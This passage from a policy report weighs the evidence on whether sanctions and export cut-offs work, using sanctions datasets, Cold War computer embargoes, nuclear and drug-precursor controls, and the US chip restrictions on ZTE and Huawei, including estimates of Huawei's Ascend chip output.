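| Democratic against autocratic targets | 47% and 28% | Success less likely against democracies, but not in every model |
| Financial sanctions alone against trade controls alone | 36% and 25% | Success less likely with export restrictions, but not in every model; no consistent effect of financial sanctions |

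There is good but not unanimous evidence that sanctions succeed more often when they cost the target more. In data from Hufbauer's team, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of national product and failed ones 1.6 per cent, excluding Iraq as an extreme case. Pape found no significant relationship, but with only five clear successes, his test could easily have missed a real one. His best counterexample is Iraq, which held out despite far heavier losses.

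Modest demands, such as the release of a political prisoner, seem easier to win, as the concession model would predict, but the size of the advantage is less certain. In the 1990 edition of the Hufbauer data, sanctions with modest aims succeeded 33 per cent of the time, and attempts to destabilise a government 52 per cent. By 2007 the figures were 51 per cent for modest aims and 31 per cent for a wider category of regime change and democratisation. The overall rate stayed at 34 per cent. The number of modest demands fell from 51 to 43 while the dataset grew, so the team must have reclassified or dropped some of them. Bapat and colleagues report that threats by themselves work better on major issues, which is hard to reconcile with their combined result.

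Drezner's prediction that allies concede more than adversaries fits one dataset well and the other badly. This may be partly because friendly countries have many trade disputes, and only the newer dataset includes them all. A more relevant result for a supplier facing a rival is that sanctions against hostile targets succeeded only nine times in the Hufbauer data, and in seven of those cases the sender also used or threatened military force.

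The two datasets give conflicting results on whether democracies are more likely to give in. Hufbauer's team suggest that dictators can more easily ignore the costs of sanctions, and Pape notes that an unpopular elite can shift the burden onto people without power. But Bapat and colleagues find that democracies are less likely to give in to threats, and they find no clear difference once sanctions are in force. A sender has little reason to expect a target's political system alone to decide the outcome.

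In a simple comparison, Morgan and colleagues find that groups of senders succeeded 51 per cent of the time and single senders 31 per cent, counting as successes only cases in which the target gave in. When Bapat and colleagues allow for other factors, the advantage of groups disappears but the effect of international institutions remains. *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* (Drury 1998) found something similar in the older data, where cooperation among senders reduced success, but only when no international organisation took part. An institution may hold a coalition together, or it may take up causes on which the major powers already agree. Hufbauer's team find no overall difference in cooperation between successes and failures, but when the demand was large, they find more cooperation in the successes.

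Sanctions that work tend to work early. In the Hufbauer data, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4. Hufbauer's team recommends imposing sanctions in full at once, because a gradual approach gives the target time to find other suppliers. But the averages do not prove that speed causes success. Senders lift sanctions when the target complies and often leave them in place when it does not, so failed sanctions last longer whatever caused them to fail. Long episodes also attract outside support for the target. Sanctions lasted more than 13 years on average when another major power assisted the target, and under six when none did.

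### Export restrictions compared with financial sanctions

Cutting off chips is an export restriction, and these have a relatively weak record. Hufbauer's team counted 40 observations with trade controls but no financial sanctions, and 10 of them succeeded. Six of the 40 used import controls alone, and three of those succeeded. The other 34 used export controls, with or without import controls, and seven of those succeeded, or 21 per cent. Export controls combined with financial sanctions did no better, at 18 per cent, but financial, export and import sanctions together succeeded 40 per cent of the time.

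In the newer data, threats to restrict exports are less likely to work than other threats, and export restrictions have no clear effect once imposed. Threats of financial sanctions are also less likely to work, but financial sanctions do somewhat better once imposed. These comparisons don't show that the type of sanction caused the result. Most of the purely financial cases were cuts in aid, often to poor and unstable countries with close ties to the sender.

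Hufbauer's team give reasons why financial sanctions might still work better than trade sanctions. A ban on exports raises the price of the goods in the target country, which rewards smugglers, and a trader can demand payment up front. A lender has to wait for repayment, so it risks losing its capital as well as facing a penalty. International finance also has fewer and larger participants, which makes it easier to police. By this reasoning, the chip industry falls between trade and finance. Chip manufacturing, like finance, has only a few large firms, but reselling servers is much more like ordinary trade. Renting out computing power somewhat resembles lending, since the supplier still has property at stake and expects payments over time.

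### A single technology with few suppliers

None of these success rates can be taken as the odds that a chip cut-off will work, because the datasets contain few cases like it. Hufbauer's team generally excluded export controls meant only to keep weapons and their ingredients from a target, but kept the Cold War embargoes on the Soviet bloc and China because those also aimed to weaken whole economies. Pape excluded strategic embargoes because they set no conditions for the target to meet. Morgan and colleagues have a category for denying strategic materials, but they include a case only if the sender wanted the target to change its behaviour.

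The Global Sanctions Data Base has no detail by product or industry, so it cannot separate a ban on advanced processors from a ban on machine parts. About 80 per cent of the sanctions relationships it recorded in 2023 did not directly restrict trade, according to Felbermayr and colleagues.

The usual measures of pressure are also poorly suited to chips. Researchers generally judge dependence by the volume of trade and measure the cost of sanctions as a share of national product. A lack of AI chips might barely affect that share in the first few years but still leave the target far behind in computing power. A success score based on compliance would not capture that loss either.

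None of the 18 factors that Bapat and colleagues tested measures how many firms can make a product or how long a substitute would take to develop. The nearest equivalent in the older data is help the target receives from another country. Hufbauer's team found such help in 11 per cent of successes and 23 per cent of failures. When sanctions sought major policy changes other than regime change or military aims, the figures were 10 and 35 per cent. This fits the prediction that concessions become rarer as the target finds alternatives, but the measure covers only open assistance, not the smuggling and covert trade that Hufbauer's team treat as part of every episode.

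The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) describes China as a primary target of American economic measures for five years running, but China is also unusually large for a target. In half of the older cases, the sender's economy was at least 105 times as large as the target's. Size alone made little difference to the outcome in those cases. Even so, Hufbauer's team advise senders to expect less from sanctions against very large targets that are also strong, stable, hostile and autocratic.

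## Earlier cut-offs of computers, nuclear equipment and drug chemicals

In the 1960s, large computers had much in common with today's AI chips. A handful of firms, nearly all American, made the fastest machines, and weapons designers wanted them. A country that could not buy one could not quickly build its own. Over the next three decades, the United States blocked sales of such machines to France, the Soviet bloc and India. It also tried to stop the spread of equipment for making nuclear explosives, and at home it shut down suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine.

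The computer cases give little support to the popular view that cut-offs backfire because the target builds a strong industry of its own. However, the targets did not give in either.

### France and the hydrogen bomb

France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960 and wanted a nuclear force under French command. In August 1963 President Kennedy set terms for American help. According to *Les supercalculateurs*, by the historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn (2013), France would have to bring its nuclear policy into line with the McMahon Act, the American law on sharing atomic secrets, and accept integration into NATO. The following April, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) made it American policy to oppose any new nuclear force outside NATO's plans.

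Some months later, Dean Rusk explained how he read the policy in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*. He thought officials should deny France anything that would significantly help it build an independent force or make the United States look like a major supplier, and should take equal care not to withhold anything else. He wanted to approve a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 because the amount was marginal and a 1959 agreement covered it. No agreement covered two pending computer sales, and he thought the main question was whether refusing them would slow the French programme enough to justify blocking private trade. He was still undecided. Washington refused the licence in May 1965.

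The United States had stated its demand clearly, but France could not meet it without defeating the purpose of its nuclear programme. President de Gaulle wanted a nuclear force so that France would not have to rely on Washington, and in 1966 he took French forces out of NATO's integrated command. But his government was willing to bargain over computers. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed that the civilian side of the French Atomic Energy Commission could buy American machines while its weapons branch could not. The civilian side had waited 17 months for this deal. The commission received a Control Data 6600, then the fastest computer on the market, in October 1967, and an IBM 360/91 in 1968.

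Such a division is hard to enforce within a single organisation. *The Beginnings of Computing Activities at the Atomic Energy Authority, 1952-1972* (Amouyal, 1990) lists the 360/91 among the computers that the commission bought for civilian and military research. Amouyal may mean only that different machines served different users, but the weapons designers' colleagues clearly had the computers that the designers wanted.

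The French government also launched Plan Calcul, a programme to build up a national computer industry, in 1966. People often describe it as France's answer to the embargo, but another cause was the American company General Electric's 1964 takeover of Bull, the leading French computer maker.

Plan Calcul did not replace the computers the United States was withholding. According to Mounier-Kuhn, the new national company, CII, was meant to make medium-sized computers for administration, and its plans for a large scientific machine were very vague. Its Iris 80 was in the class of a mid-range IBM 360, far below the model the Atomic Energy Commission was importing. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, finds that the government had hoped for an ordinary commercial industry but ended up as the programme's funder, entrepreneur and customer. In 1975 the government agreed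 to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, a company under American control. French users had meanwhile kept buying abroad. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country except the United States.

The time France took to develop a hydrogen bomb seems to be better evidence that the embargo worked. France exploded its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic test. The same step took the United States a little over seven years, Britain four years and seven months, the Soviet Union four years, and China less than three.

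The embargo was probably not the main cause, since more than five of those eight and a half years had passed before Washington refused the licence. Pierre Billaud, who directed the weapons design centre at Limeil from 1962 to 1966, blames the French authorities. The defence ministry refused to pay for hydrogen bomb research because it wanted simpler warheads sooner, and de Gaulle confirmed that choice in 1963. He changed course only when he realised that China might have a hydrogen bomb before France, and in January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968. Billaud also recalls that his centre already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch, but lacked the right idea.

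Billaud lost his post under pressure from ministers, so he had reason to blame them, but blaming the embargo would have excused him just as well. China moved quickly without access to any American computers, which supports his account.

Even so, more computing power might have saved France some time. In June 1965, a month after the refusal, the head of Limeil's fusion branch asked for all the centre's computing capacity to develop a new program. Billaud would not give up the other work and removed him. The quarrel suggests that computer time was scarce. The breakthrough of April 1967 began with an unexpected result that staff noticed in their computer calculations. With faster machines they might have found it earlier, though nobody can say how much earlier.

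The ban on computers for the French weapons branch lasted into the 1970s, even after American policy had changed. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* documents that the Nixon administration secretly dropped its opposition to the French nuclear force and began to help it. In 1974 officials still told IBM not to discuss a computer for French weapons work. Yet Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had hinted to the French that he would view such a request favourably, and they ordered a Control Data 7600.

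When Control Data applied for a licence in July 1975, some officials suggested that, in return, France should sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty or take a stricter line on exporting nuclear plants. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, two of Kissinger's advisers, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, thought France was extremely unlikely to sign the treaty for the sake of one computer. They thought it made more sense to link the sale to nuclear exports, but doubted that one machine gave enough leverage for that either.

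In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* (1976), Kissinger advised making an exception for the 7600. He wrote that a refusal might slow French weapons work somewhat but would not stop it, and that the French could try to make do by combining several less advanced American computers they already owned. He hoped approval would make them more cooperative on nuclear exports. Twelve years after the 1964 memorandum, France had not put its force under NATO, and the United States was looking for a way out of its own policy.

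### Copied computers in the Soviet bloc

The Soviet Union and its allies faced a broader embargo, which the United States and its allies coordinated from about 1950 through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom's members wanted to keep militarily useful technology out of Soviet hands and set no terms for lifting the controls altogether, so the embargo was a policy of denial rather than coercion.

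In the late 1960s the Soviet bloc decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360. The CIA attributed the choice to the 360's success as a mass-produced machine and to the hope of using its software library, then the world's largest. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes the resulting family, called Ryad, as effectively a reverse-engineered 360. The computers were backward by Western and Japanese standards but still important to the bloc's economies.

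The Soviet bloc copied IBM's 360 to save time and money, but the work was slow. IBM announced the 360 in 1964, and the first Ryad machines appeared in 1972. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* puts the project at least three years behind schedule. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimates that the bloc built only 10 to 15 per cent of the machines it had expected to produce between 1971 and 1975.

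CIA analysts judged that IBM's technical information, some of it public and some proprietary, had helped the Ryad engineers more than the IBM machines they studied. The Soviet Union could get computer designs more easily than the technology for mass-producing integrated circuits and precise circuit boards. It was trying hard to buy this technology in the West, but CoCom and the United States withheld it. A customer who can't make a computer's components in quantity is little better off for having its design, at least for the first few years.

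Copying also kept the bloc behind. Its engineers could start copying an IBM design only after IBM had finished it, and they had to keep later models compatible with the first. The CIA put the lag in general-purpose computers at about seven years in the mid-1970s and expected it to grow. If, for example, computers doubled in speed every two years, a seven-year lag would mean machines about one-eleventh as fast as the newest ones. By 1985, the American lead ranged from at least three years in internal memory to more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985).

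The same assessment gives several domestic reasons for this gap. CIA analysts found that Soviet factories sacrificed quality to meet production quotas, and that managers had little reason to risk trying anything new. Design institutes worked so separately from factories that engineers sometimes had to redesign a product before a plant could make it. With these problems, the Soviet Union would probably have lagged even under free trade. But the machinery that CoCom withheld might have eased some of them by making it easier to mass-produce reliable parts.

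Cappiello (2010), a history thesis on the 1960s, concludes that Soviet technology policy responded to changes in Western controls, and that policies on both sides widened the technology gap far more than anyone had expected. This seems the safest reading. The Soviet bloc stayed well behind throughout, but nobody has separated the effect of the controls from that of central planning.

Evasion is even harder to measure. The Soviet Union ran a large effort to obtain Western technology through spies and intermediaries, but the US National Academies, in a review for the government, warned that the evidence was fragmentary. The few cases that investigators had uncovered might not be typical.

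A National Academies panel linked the loosening of computer controls to falling prices, high production volumes and the growing number of manufacturers, as well as political change in the East. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990) reports that in August 1990 the Commerce Department licensed the sale of six Control Data mainframes, worth $32 million, to analyse the safety of Soviet nuclear power reactors. The company described them as the most powerful computers the West had ever sent to the Soviet Union.

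American supercomputers remained off limits to Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories. After more than forty years of controls, these laboratories, Russia's most important computer users, were still trying to buy American machines. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs* describes a later request that included a machine at least ten times as fast as any computer then in Russia. Washington refused, but the laboratories obtained American computers without licences, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 over one of the sales.

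### India and the PARAM

India is the case most often cited as proof that denial backfires. In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy American Cray supercomputers, mainly to forecast the monsoon. The US government worried that India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, would use them to design weapons, or that the technology would leak to the Soviet Union. It refused to sell the model India had asked for. After long negotiations it supplied a smaller one, the Cray X-MP/14, for weather forecasting in New Delhi, with safeguards against other uses. A scientific institute in Bangalore that also wanted a Cray did not get one.

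In 1988 the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it three years to build an Indian supercomputer. C-DAC finished on time and presented the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The machine reached high speeds by dividing a calculation among many small processors. Its nominal speed was in the same range as that of the Cray India had bought, although scientists had to rewrite their programs to make use of it.

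C-DAC took three years, much less time than the Soviet effort, but its task was much easier because it could buy the processors from Inmos, a British company. Indian engineers built the connections between them, wrote the software and assembled the machine. Later PARAM models used processors from American companies, including Sun, IBM and Intel. India gained a capable group of supercomputer builders, but no Indian company became a significant maker of the processors.

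The case also shows that the effect of a cut-off depends heavily on which layer of a product the supplier controls. The United States could refuse to sell a finished Cray, but by the late 1980s a buyer could get similar performance from cheap, generally available parts. The National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994) observes that leading-edge technology was reaching the mainstream only a few years after its introduction. Ordinary commercial computers were overtaking the old export limits everywhere, which is a reason to doubt that PARAM by itself led Washington to relax its rules in the 1990s.

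All three countries started a national computer programme after the denials, but none of the programmes produced a rival to the American suppliers. The French and Indian programmes concentrated on designing and assembling systems, which their engineers could do, and left the hardest components to foreigners. The Soviet bloc had to make the components as well and fell further behind. These cases do not prove that a cut-off can never create a strong industry, because all three countries had smaller or less efficient electronics industries than China has now, and their governments spent far less.

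### Nuclear equipment and the case of Pakistan

Kissinger hoped to use a computer to win French help on nuclear exports because France was about to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. India's nuclear test in 1974 had alarmed the countries that exported nuclear technology, and they had begun meeting in London to agree on common rules.

The suppliers soon disagreed about what the rules meant. In a March 1976 reply to Kissinger, listed in the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*, French foreign minister Jean Sauvagnargues argued that the sale followed the principles agreed in London, that Washington had known about it for almost a year, and that France would sign that week. He called the American campaign against French nuclear exports "tendentious". France abandoned the contract in 1978, after continued American pressure.

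By then Pakistan had another route to a bomb. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan had returned from the Netherlands with knowledge of European gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and from 1976 he led a programme to build them. His agents bought many of the parts from European companies, often before governments had thought to control them. Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

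This history fits the argument of R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear security researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argued that supply controls cannot stop a determined state from enriching uranium. The basic centrifuge dates from around 1960, and he found in his review of past programmes that small teams with modest resources had repeatedly built one. A state that needs only a simple centrifuge can make the equipment it cannot buy. Kemp concluded that governments would do better to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

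The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch, in *Frustration and Delay* (2019), accepts that controls have often failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes but finds that they made the programmes slower, harder and more expensive. Pakistan's experience also supports this finding. It lost the French plant, and it did not start up its own reactor for making weapons plutonium until 1998. As exporting countries closed gaps in their rules, Khan's network had to work through front companies and make more of the parts at home. Delay is valuable because it gives time for governments to change, or for a rival or patron to offer a better alternative to the bomb. During the 1980s, however, the United States did not use the time well. It wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and for most of the decade it gave aid while the enrichment programme went on.

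Kemp and Koch disagree more about what counts as success than about the facts. For a state that wants a few bombs, a poor and late substitute is good enough, because even a small arsenal can deter an attack. Kemp's point is therefore a serious one for nuclear policy, but it applies less well to a product that the target needs in large and growing quantities to keep up with a competitor. A Soviet computer that was seven years out of date left the Soviet Union behind, even if Soviet engineers had built it themselves. In such a case, the kind of delay Koch describes would matter more, and it would be less necessary for the target's own effort to fail outright.

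Supply controls may also deter states from starting a programme, as Miller found American sanctions did. Pakistan's case can't be used to test this, because Pakistan was among the most determined states.

### The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers

None of these cases allows a clean measurement of a cut-off's effect, because each lasted for years while much else was changing. A sudden cut-off in the American drug market comes closer to an experiment. In May 1995 the US government shut down two companies that had been supplying more than half of the precursor chemicals used to make methamphetamine in the country.

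In *The War on Drugs*, the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009) compared conditions before and after the action, concentrating on California. They used government records of the drug's price and purity, and data on hospital and treatment admissions, arrestees' drug tests, and crime. They had no comparable market unaffected by the action, but the changes were so large and came so soon afterwards that a gradual trend could hardly explain them.

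| Measure | Change after the cut-off | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | About 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | About 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell by 35% | About 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | About 18 months |
| Property and violent crime | No substantial fall | – |

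Drug makers evidently found other suppliers much sooner than any government in the computer cases built a replacement. Many firms around the world made the same chemicals for legal medicines, so closing two of them removed a large share of the supply only briefly. Purity took over a year longer than price to recover, so a researcher who tracked only price would have declared the recovery complete too early. The equivalent mistake for chips would be to count the processors a target obtains without checking how good they are.

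The crime figures suggest that denial can succeed without achieving its ultimate purpose. The action made the drug scarce and people used less of it, as its planners must have wanted. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, which many people would have expected to follow.

None of the targets in these cases tried to take the supply by force, as Japan did after losing access to American oil in 1941. The other responses often occurred together:

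| Case | Comply | Negotiate | Retaliate | Evade | Substitute | Seize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, large computers | No | Yes; civilian purchases from 1966 | No clear case | Possibly, through shared civilian machines | Older American computers; Plan Calcul built only smaller ones | No |
| Soviet bloc, computers | No | Some sales under licence | No clear case | Yes, on an unknown scale | Ryad from 1972, about seven years behind | No |
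| India, supercomputers | In part; accepted safeguards | Yes; bought a smaller Cray | No clear case | No clear case | PARAM in three years, with imported processors | No |
| Pakistan, nuclear equipment | No | Yes, without giving up enrichment | No clear case | Yes, through European suppliers | Weapons-grade uranium in about ten years | No |
| Methamphetamine makers, precursors | No | No | No | Yes | New sources; price recovered in 4 months, purity in about 18 | No |

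## Two companies cut off from American chips: ZTE and Huawei

In April 2018 the US government barred ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, from buying American parts. In May 2019 it restricted sales to Huawei, the largest. ZTE's main operations stopped within weeks, and it soon accepted terms that included replacing its entire board. Huawei never reached such a settlement. It lost most of its phone business, recovered, and now makes China's leading AI chips.

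### ZTE's false statements and the ban

For years ZTE broke a US embargo by selling Iran equipment containing American parts. It also shipped equipment to North Korea. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended $300 million of the penalties and a seven-year denial order, on condition that ZTE committed no further violations and answered the bureau's questions truthfully.

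ZTE had told the government in two letters that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees involved in the violations. In February 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for details of their pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses. According to the bureau's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order*, ZTE asked in its defence why it would risk a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending letters and docking bonuses.

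ZTE would have lost very little by complying, and most likely failed to do so because it did not expect anyone to check. During the earlier investigation it had set up a team of employees to destroy records of its Iranian business, and its false claims that it had disciplined employees went uncorrected for 15 months. Even a severe threat does little to deter violations that the target expects to hide.

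The bureau activated the ban on 15 April 2018. It reasoned that if $892 million in penalties had not made ZTE truthful, another $300 million was unlikely to. ZTE (2018) said it had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and trained over 65,000 employees.

American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of the components in ZTE's products, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. This share understates ZTE's dependence, because ZTE could not sell a phone without its Qualcomm processor. On 9 May, 24 days after the ban, ZTE told investors that its major operating activities had ceased, as Reuters' *China's ZTE Corp says main business operations cease due to US ban* reports.

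### The settlement and its effects

Four days later President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business and that he had instructed the Commerce Department to arrange it. Law enforcement and intelligence officials had advised against this, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). ZTE and the bureau signed a new agreement on 7 June. ZTE had to pay a further $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, and replace the whole board and senior leadership of both companies named in the order. It also had to accept a team of compliance coordinators for ten years. The team would be chosen by the bureau, report to it, and monitor ZTE's compliance in real time.

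Thompson Hine explains that the ban stayed in force until ZTE had met the conditions for lifting it. The U.S. Department of Commerce lifted it in July, shortly after ZTE deposited the escrow money, according to the department's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). Total penalties came to $2.29 billion.

The new agreement was better designed than the 2017 one. The compliance team made it harder for ZTE to hide violations, although ZTE already had a court-appointed monitor when the bureau caught it lying. The escrow money was the kind of pledge Schelling recommended for promises that take years to keep. The bureau also imposed a new denial order and suspended it for ten years, so it could repeat the threat without a new investigation of the old offences.

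ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan in 2018 and returned to profit the next year. By the end of 2025 the Commerce Department had not reactivated the ban, which suggests that ZTE had avoided another export scandal on the scale of the Iranian one. Outsiders can't tell much more because the coordinators' work is mostly confidential. In March 2022, however, a federal judge found that ZTE had violated its probation through a visa-fraud scheme involving a former research director, though he let the probation end without further punishment. In December 2025 Reuters reported that ZTE might pay more than $1 billion to settle American allegations of bribery abroad. The ban seems to have changed how ZTE handled American export rules, but there is less reason to think that it changed the company's conduct in general.

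The ban probably also added urgency to China's effort to reduce its dependence on foreign chips, which had been under way since at least 2014. It showed Chinese officials that Washington could close a company with tens of thousands of employees in less than a month. On 28 May 2018, with ZTE still shut down, Xi told a meeting of Chinese scientists that the country could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. The following year the government set up a second national chip fund of about 204 billion yuan, compared with about 139 billion for the first.

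### Huawei's sixteen months of warning

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, citing national security and alleged violations of the sanctions on Iran. The listing was much weaker than ZTE's denial order, and a temporary licence let American companies support Huawei's existing networks and phones until August 2020. More importantly, TSMC could still make chips for Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, HiSilicon.

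Huawei used the time to stockpile, and its inventories rose 73 per cent in 2019, to about 167 billion yuan. Its annual reports show that revenue grew 19 per cent in 2019 and 4 per cent in 2020, so the cut-off would appear to have failed if judged on those two years alone.

In May 2020 the department used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign factories from making HiSilicon's designs with American equipment. In August it extended the rule to chips designed by other companies. TSMC's shipments ended in mid-September, sixteen months after the original listing. Two months later Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of Chinese dealers and a company backed by the Shenzhen government. Under its new owners, Honor could buy Qualcomm chips again.

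Huawei's revenue fell 29 per cent in 2021. Analysts estimate that its phone sales dropped from about 240 million in 2019 to roughly 35 million in 2021. Excluding Honor, which had been selling about 70 million phones a year, sales fell from around 170 million to 35 million, or about 80 per cent. The damage would probably have been worse if Washington had not licensed Qualcomm to sell Huawei chips for older 4G phones.

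Huawei tried some negotiation. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, offered in 2019 to license its 5G technology to a Western company, which could have competed with Huawei. His daughter Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer, admitted in 2021 to misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran, as part of a deal that ended her detention in Canada. Neither step got Huawei off the Entity List. The company itself pleaded not guilty to the American criminal charges.

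Huawei returned to the market for high-end phones in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had made the phone's processor on a 7-nanometre process. This surprised many people in Washington, but the process was a generation behind the 5-nanometre one TSMC had used for its last Huawei phone processor in 2020. SMIC also relied on foreign equipment. After three years Huawei had found a substitute that was good enough for Chinese phone buyers. By 2024 its revenue was back to 97 per cent of the 2020 level.

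### What the Ascend chips are made of

Huawei announced its Ascend AI processors in 2018, before the Entity Listing, but the cut-off helped give them a market. Once other Chinese companies lost access to Nvidia's best chips and came under pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese ones, Huawei became their main alternative. It expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

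Many of these chips contain foreign parts. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, contained processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2025, CSIS reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies, which Huawei obtained through intermediaries. Each 910C needs two dies, so that would be enough for about a million chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced only 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025.

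Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output is 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The table breaks down Huawei's output by source of memory. A 910C counts as 0.78 of an H100, as calculated earlier, and either version of the Ascend 950 counts as about half.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
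|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 335,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign, smuggled | 40,000 |

By this calculation, about 43 per cent of the computing power Huawei produces in 2026 depends on foreign memory. Chinese companies built up more than 10 million stacks of this memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

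The other large part of Huawei's output, the 950PR, avoids the shortage by using slower memory. This works reasonably well for processing a user's prompt, which the chip does all at once, but less well for generating the answer, when the chip must repeatedly read the model from memory.

Processor dies are a less immediate problem than memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Ascend production would need at most 20,000 wafers a month, while SMIC could process 45,000 a month on its advanced lines by the end of 2025. However, SMIC gets fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC. Chinese memory makers are further behind. According to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume in November 2026. Huawei has not named the supplier of the memory it markets as its own.

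The shortage also shows in prices. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, which was 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Chinese chipmakers were typically paying several times the foreign price for high-bandwidth memory on the grey market. Epoch AI had assumed that the 950DT cost $20,000 and calculated that Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. At $37,000 the ratio is about six, if the B300 still costs $40,000.

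More Chinese memory would narrow Huawei's gap with Nvidia, but most of the gap would remain. Epoch AI compares the two companies' output, assuming that Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is almost 200 times as large. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory but get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output should be about 100 times as large. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

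These forecasts depend on assumptions about factories that have not yet reached full production. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that favours keeping the controls, gives similar figures. It puts Huawei's computing power at 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and promises the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to its *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026). It rates a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s at 8 exaflops (8 billion billion operations a second) at 8-bit precision, or about 1,950 trillion operations a second per chip. That is roughly the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The earlier launch also does not necessarily mean more chips, because Huawei admitted at the event where it announced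 these dates that supply could not keep up, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's own data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. The cut-off has had a large effect in denying Huawei computing power, but the company still has enough chips to supply some Chinese AI developers, and it has made none of the concessions that ZTE made.

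### Why ZTE settled and Huawei did not

Several differences between the companies could explain the contrast, and two cases are too few to measure how much each difference mattered. Comparing them can still rule out some simple explanations, and changes within each company over time help narrow down the rest.

ZTE faced a clear demand and had a way to end the ban, while Huawei had neither. Washington never published a list of steps that would get Huawei off the Entity List. Many American officials considered Huawei's role in other countries' phone networks a danger in itself, which no fine or new board would have removed. This difference fits Schelling's and Nephew's advice to state the terms. But ZTE also had clear terms in 2017 and broke them. It cooperated only after its supplies stopped, so clear terms were not enough without a threat it took seriously and a real chance of getting caught.

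Trump's intervention complicates this explanation. The April 2018 order imposed a seven-year ban with no conditions for early release. Trump then decided to give ZTE a way out, partly as a favour to Xi. The ban had made ZTE willing to accept almost any terms, but without Trump it might have gone out of business before being offered a settlement. He also made friendly gestures towards Huawei, and said in June 2019 that American companies could keep selling to it. The Commerce Department granted some licences, but then tightened the rules in 2020. Trump's goodwill did not guarantee Huawei a deal when much of the government wanted the company weakened.

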